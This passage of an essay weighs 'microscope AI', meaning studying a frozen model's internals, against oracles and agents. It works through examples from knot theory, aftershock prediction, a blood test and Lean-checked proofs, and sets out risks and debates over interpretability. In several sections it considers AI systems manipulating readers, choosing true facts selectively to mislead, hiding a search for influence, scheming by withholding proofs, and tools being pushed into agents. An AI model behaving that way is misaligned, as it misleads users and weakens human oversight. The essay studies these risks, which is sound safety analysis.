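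Duede's clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and its signature, a whole number that captures algebraic information about it. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, which suggested that some connection existed. To see which quantities mattered, they measured how sensitive the network's error L was to each input xᵢ, averaged over the training examples:

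rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Three quantities stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a new one, which they called the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke the proposed rule, so they revised it and proved that, for some constant c,

|2 · signature − slope| ≤ c · volume · (injectivity radius)⁻³

for every hyperbolic knot, a large class of knots. Volume and injectivity radius are two more geometric quantities. Anyone who follows the proof has a complete reason to believe the theorem without knowing that a network was involved. The failed first guess is just as instructive, because the network's hints and the mathematicians' intuition had together produced a false claim, and a test that used neither of them exposed it.

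In Duede's other example, geophysicists wanted to predict where aftershocks would occur after an earthquake. The best existing theory had an AUROC of 0.583, and a network reached 0.85. The researchers found that three known physical quantities, all related to stress in the rock, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. That agreement shows only that the three quantities describe the network. In Duede's account, the support for the revised theory is that it fits basic physics and predicts real aftershocks better than the old theory did.

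Neither group had to look far inside its network. The mathematicians measured how sensitive their network was to its inputs, which Duede says only saved them time, and the geophysicists used their network's predictions. Duede's argument therefore applies equally to an oracle's answers, which scientists can test in the same ways. Defenders of microscope AI can use this argument to answer the complaint that an extracted finding is no better founded than an oracle's answer, but they must then give up the idea that reading the internals makes the finding better founded.

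The argument is also less complete for a blood test than for a theorem, because a trial settles only the claim it tests, whereas a proof settles the whole claim. Goodfire's trial tested the claim that certain measurements tend to differ in people with Alzheimer's disease, but not whether the disease causes the difference. Anyone who believes that it does is still relying on the pattern in Pleiades or on general biological knowledge.

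How people found an idea can also affect how much a test of it proves. In the example with 12 patients and 13 healthy people, a useless measurement would reach an AUROC of 0.78 or more about once in a hundred attempts. So a score of 0.78 is fairly good evidence if researchers tested only one idea. If they tested 50 unrelated, useless ideas from a model on the same 25 people, the chance of at least one such score would be more than one in three. Readers therefore need to know how many ideas the model supplied and how many failed.

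Goodfire avoided most of this problem by choosing its eleven measurements from the Oxford data alone. But it tried several combinations on the second group, so the 0.84 for all three kinds of measurement is a little less certain than the 0.78. A large new study of one fixed test would remove the problem, no matter how many ideas had been tried before.

Oh would object to separating discovery from justification this sharply. In Oh's view, interpretability methods help create knowledge, because scientists' theories influence which methods they use, and what they find influences which theories they test next. Goodfire could turn its finding into a trial because biologists already knew how to measure fragment length. If the nine features had tracked an unnamed property, like the ideas in the chess study, the company might have set them aside as uninterpretable, even if they had predicted the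 disease better.

People can therefore justify an extracted finding independently only if they can restate it in terms that don't require the model. This is easy for fragment length. It isn't yet possible for the chess concepts, but it is for the moves they recommend, so players could use a rival engine or a series of games to decide whether to adopt them.

The origin of a finding matters again if a test fails. If the fragment-length test does no better than chance in larger groups, Prima Mente will need to know whether Pleiades learned a quirk of the Oxford samples, Goodfire misread what Pleiades had learned, or the eleven measurements left out something essential. Each problem would need a different fix, and the company could tell them apart only by going back to the model and its training data.

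## What safety benefit remains

How well the fragment-length test works on larger groups of patients doesn't depend on whether Goodfire got the idea by studying Pleiades or by asking a chatbot. If all the protection comes from outside checks, such as testing on more patients, then studying a model's internals is no safer than asking it questions, but some risks have little to do with false claims.

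### Four arrangements and five risks

Developers could use what a trained model has learned in several ways. They could let the model act as an agent. They could use it as an oracle that either chooses answers for their effect on the user, like the one Yudkowsky described, or only predicts. Or they could freeze the model and only study it, without letting readers' reactions affect its training. The ratings below are rough judgements of how these arrangements compare.

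| Risk | Agent | Oracle that chooses answers for their effect | Oracle that only predicts | Model that is only studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct action | High | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Manipulation | High | High | Low | Very low |
| Honest error from bad concepts | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Over-reliance | High | High | High | Medium, or high if a model writes the labels |
| Harmful use of true findings | High | High | High | Medium for now |

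An agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone reviews them. Oracles act only through their users, but running a program that an oracle wrote gives it a way to act. An oracle that chooses answers for their effect might exploit this, while a predictor's program would do harm only by accident or by imitating harmful code. Researchers who study a model don't run anything it writes. But if they connect their findings to software that acts automatically, the whole system becomes an agent.

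Agents and effect-choosing oracles can both use predictions of how people will react, so both can manipulate people if their goals are slightly wrong. Byrnes's argument about consequence modelling supports the safety of the predicting oracle and the studied model equally. But the predicting oracle's output imitates authors. If a city council asks it to complete a memo about a proposed airport, it will write what such an author would probably write, and memo writers often want to persuade. A researcher studying the same model's internals might find representations of persuasive writers, but would not have to read a persuasive memo. Neither arrangement is completely safe, because training might have produced a hidden search for ways to influence readers.

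All four arrangements inherit the errors that training left in the model, and an agent also acts on them. An effect-choosing oracle with a benevolent goal might look for words that the user won't misunderstand, which a predicting oracle doesn't aim to do. Studying the internals can show that a concept is unfamiliar, but the tools add their own errors. None of the three non-agent arrangements has a clear advantage over the other two here.

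People are likely to over-rely on agents because they often see only the finished work, and on oracles because fluent explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, as they did in the experiments on chatbots. Someone has to interpret a bare list of features before it can convince anyone, and that work gives people a chance to notice mistakes. If another model writes the labels, readers are again relying on fluent sentences.

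A true finding about how to make a virus more contagious is as dangerous when someone extracts it from a model's features as when the model states it in an answer. An agent could even help carry out an attack with the virus. For now, interpreting features takes time and expertise, which limits how many people could misuse them, but better tools will remove that obstacle.

Most of the protection against manipulation comes from training an oracle only to predict. Studying the model's internals instead of asking it questions adds a little more.

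### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the best evidence for the rival view, that checking protects people and the route to a claim doesn't matter. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, concerned maps F that turn n complex numbers into n others using polynomials. According to the conjecture, if the determinant of F's partial derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo F. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, it is enough to confirm that

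det(∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ) = c ≠ 0 everywhere, and F(a) = F(b) for two different points a and b

No map can undo F if F sends two points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Checking it also takes little background. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, admits to not having known about the conjecture before its disproof.

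The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case because its proof is long. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k labels, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. The conjecture states that for any small ε > 0 there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no labelling satisfies more than ε. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

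In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of a conjecture, along with hundreds of other mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof read as if its author were on psychedelics. The certificate therefore gave people an excellent reason to believe the theorem without understanding the proof or examining the model that wrote it.

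In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to produce an even longer proof, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need 201 days to finish it.

For results like these, the rival view is right about both error and deception. Unless Lean has a bug, a model can't get it to accept a false theorem, whether by mistake or on purpose. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. If people choose the statements themselves and look only at whether Lean accepts a proof, a scheming oracle can do little except withhold proofs.

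Checking doesn't prevent harmful uses of a true result, and a confirmed recipe for a weapon is more dangerous than an unconfirmed one. Checking also doesn't stop a model from influencing what people work on. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard a rumour of an AI proof and decided, before they had a proof to check, to rush to publish a milestone result of their own.

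### Questions without a quick check

A government can't run a controlled experiment to find out whether sanctions will end a war. It has to rely more on judgement, which makes the source of a claim matter much more. Iizuka's formula, in which b is the probability that the reader judges a claim correctly, shows how much more.

| Reader judges correctly | Share of beliefs that are true, source right 90% of the time | Share of beliefs that are true, source right 60% of the time |
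|---|---|---|
| 100% (b = 1) | 100% | 100% |
| 90% (b = 0.9) | 99% | 93% |
| 55% (b = 0.55) | 92% | 65% |

The rival view is therefore correct for mathematics but wrong for much of strategy and policy. Hubinger expects microscope AI to work best for high-level, big-picture decisions, and b is often low for these decisions. When b is low, protection against a manipulative source matters most, but findings are also hardest to confirm.

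A source can also mislead people with claims that are all true, a danger the formula leaves out. Suppose 100 true considerations bear on the sanctions, and an oracle presents five. It has about 75 million sets of five to choose from. Some would lead almost anyone to support the sanctions and others to oppose them, though every set would pass a fact-check. A model that does no consequence modelling can't choose the set that best serves a goal of its own. But its ontology may still make some considerations easier to find than others, so its readers can end up with a lopsided view that nobody intended.

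By studying the internals, researchers can also break a forecast into parts that people can examine, even when nobody can check the forecast as a whole. Suppose they find that a model's forecasts about sanctions depend heavily on how much food the target country imports. They can alter that feature in the model and see whether the forecast changes, then look up import figures and compare past sanctions. This is an advantage over asking an oracle, which could name food imports as its reason even if that reason had no effect on its forecast.

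The advantage is limited because altering the feature tests only what the model relies on. A government could learn exactly why a model made a forecast and still have little idea whether the forecast was right. There are few comparable past cases of sanctions, and with hundreds of features to try, some will fit those cases by chance.

### Doubts about learning from internals

These benefits depend on finding something worth knowing inside a model. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that interpretability had been mostly useless for discovering facts about the world. When McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, they searched only for chess concepts people already knew. Go players learn from programs' moves without studying the programs' weights. Charbel-Raphaël also doubts that anyone could learn category theory, a branch of mathematics,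 by reverse-engineering Terence Tao's brain.

The post adds a dilemma about new knowledge. If a fact is already on the internet, people can look it up without extracting it from a model. If it isn't, finding it usually takes experiments or active thought, so the model would have to be an agent. The data might contain patterns that no one has described, but Charbel-Raphaël suspects that a model capable enough to find them without exploring might be too dangerous.

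The blood-test study is good evidence against that last step. Pleiades ran no experiments and is not a dangerous general intelligence, yet studying it led Goodfire to fragment length. The study is small and doesn't establish that such discoveries will be common, but it shows that studying a model can suggest one even if the model isn't an agent.

The chess study also appeared after the post. The post's author has since called the study very impressive, but expects future general-purpose systems to teach people such concepts directly. That seems likely for chess, where the grandmasters were already learning from AlphaZero's moves. Direct teaching is less reassuring in subjects where people can't tell a good teacher from a manipulative one.

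Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to the post that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew how it worked. Charbel-Raphaël answered that the same argument would support almost any research programme. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more specific defence. If tools can identify what a model is thinking about, two AI systems in a debate could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. This would use interpretability to supervise models that do answer questions, so it lends little support to microscope AI.

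Charbel-Raphaël also warns that partial understanding can give people a false sense of control, and that interpretability research could help developers build more capable systems. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thinks understanding networks will probably speed up AI progress, but bets that the benefits will be greater. This trade-off is awkward for microscope AI, because a tool meant to make agents unnecessary could help other people build better agents.

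### Networks too large to understand

Another objection is that nobody will ever fully understand a useful network, and that the part nobody understands matters. This is a serious problem for Hubinger's safety check but a smaller one for extracting findings. Goodfire needed to understand only one pattern among Pleiades's 7 billion parameters to build its twelve-number test. But researchers need to know something about the entire network to verify that a model contains no search for ways to influence its readers.

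Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability* that networks must be simpler than they look. A polynomial with 175 billion adjustable numbers, as many as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has, could fit its training data perfectly but fail on new data. GPT-3 handles new text well, so Bushnaq concludes that the algorithm it runs can be described much more briefly than by listing its weights.

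The mathematics behind this starts from the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so each extra parameter counts against the model. The derivation assumes that different parameter values always produce different functions, which isn't true of neural networks. It isn't true even of the tiny model f(x) = a · b · x, where a = 2 and b = 3 give the same function as a = 1 and b = 6, so the model has two parameters but behaves as if it had one. In a large network, the weights may be able to change in a huge number of directions without affecting performance, and each direction in effect reduces k by one.

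This is a good argument that shorter descriptions exist, but they may still be too long for people to read. Olah imagines that a faithful translation of a network into readable code might be as large as the Linux kernel. In a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that even an explanation a thousand times shorter than a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages.

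*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* compares networks to bridges, which engineers can analyse as systems of beams and rods without tracking every crystal in the steel. If a network's large-scale behaviour is similarly independent of its small-scale details, researchers could look for deception at the larger scale and ignore most of the rest. The post presents this as plausible, but not as more than 50% likely.

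The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has a different answer, which is to let a computer do the checking. The proposal by davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, has people and AI systems build a formal model of the world and a formal list of outcomes to avoid. A program then tries to prove that an AI system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, meets a condition such as

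P(harm | policy) ≤ δ for every P in M

M is a set of probability distributions, which allows for uncertainty about how the world works. δ is the highest risk that people will accept. The program examines the entire network, including parts that nobody can interpret. Other AI systems can suggest where to look for a proof, but a bad suggestion wastes time and can't make a false proof pass. People have to trust a small, verified checker, much as they trust Lean to check 17.4 million lines that nobody will read.

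The comparison with Lean also shows why the plan is difficult. The Riemann hypothesis has a short, exact statement. A proof that a policy is safe applies to the real world only if M is accurate enough, and davidad acknowledges that a formal model is only a map. For a microscope, people would have to define mathematically what it means for a network to search for ways to influence its readers, and there is no agreed definition for a program to check against.

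davidad's second suggestion is closer to microscope AI. People would keep only the parts of a learned model of the world that they fully understand, and act on those. Goodfire did something similar with its twelve-number test. davidad thinks the approach is probably feasible for models of the world but not for policies, since the best play in Go is far beyond what anyone understands even though the rules are simple.

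Acting only on what people understand would be a strong safeguard, but it would work for an oracle's answers too. It would also have meant giving up nearly all of OpenAI's new mathematics in October 2026, and it would mean giving up the concepts in the chess study that the grandmasters struggled to describe.

### Competing with agents

Safety benefits also depend on whether anyone chooses to use microscopes. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because agents don't have to wait for people to approve each step and can decide what to investigate. Olah mostly agrees, and concedes that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive.

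*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's own recommendations might add to the pressure to turn it into an agent. If a user asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow, those resources include the tool, so the best plan may be to let it act. People who study a model could reach the same conclusion without the model suggesting it, because acting on each finding by hand is slow.

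Events have mostly supported Gwern's forecast. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, reports that many people in Silicon Valley called 2025 "the year of the agent", and notes that older machine-learning models spread slowly because using them took highly specialised skills. Microscope AI requires such skills today, while anyone who can type can instruct an agent. By late 2026 agents were ordinary commercial products. The year's most striking mathematical discoveries also came from what models wrote, without anyone having to examine the models' internals.

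Microscopes could still be useful without replacing agents. A company with a large collection of blood samples may learn more by studying a model trained on them than by having an agent search the scientific literature. But using a microscope this way would protect only the people who rely on the finding. If one company in ten replaced its agents with microscopes, the other nine companies' agents would be as dangerous as before.

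Olah saw two ways microscopes might do more than this. Machine-learning researchers might come to value understanding their models over beating benchmarks. Or a leading group with very good interpretability tools might be far enough ahead to use only microscopes for a while, perhaps long enough to work out how to make agents safe. A lead of that size looks unlikely at the moment, since OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's models came less than seven weeks apart.
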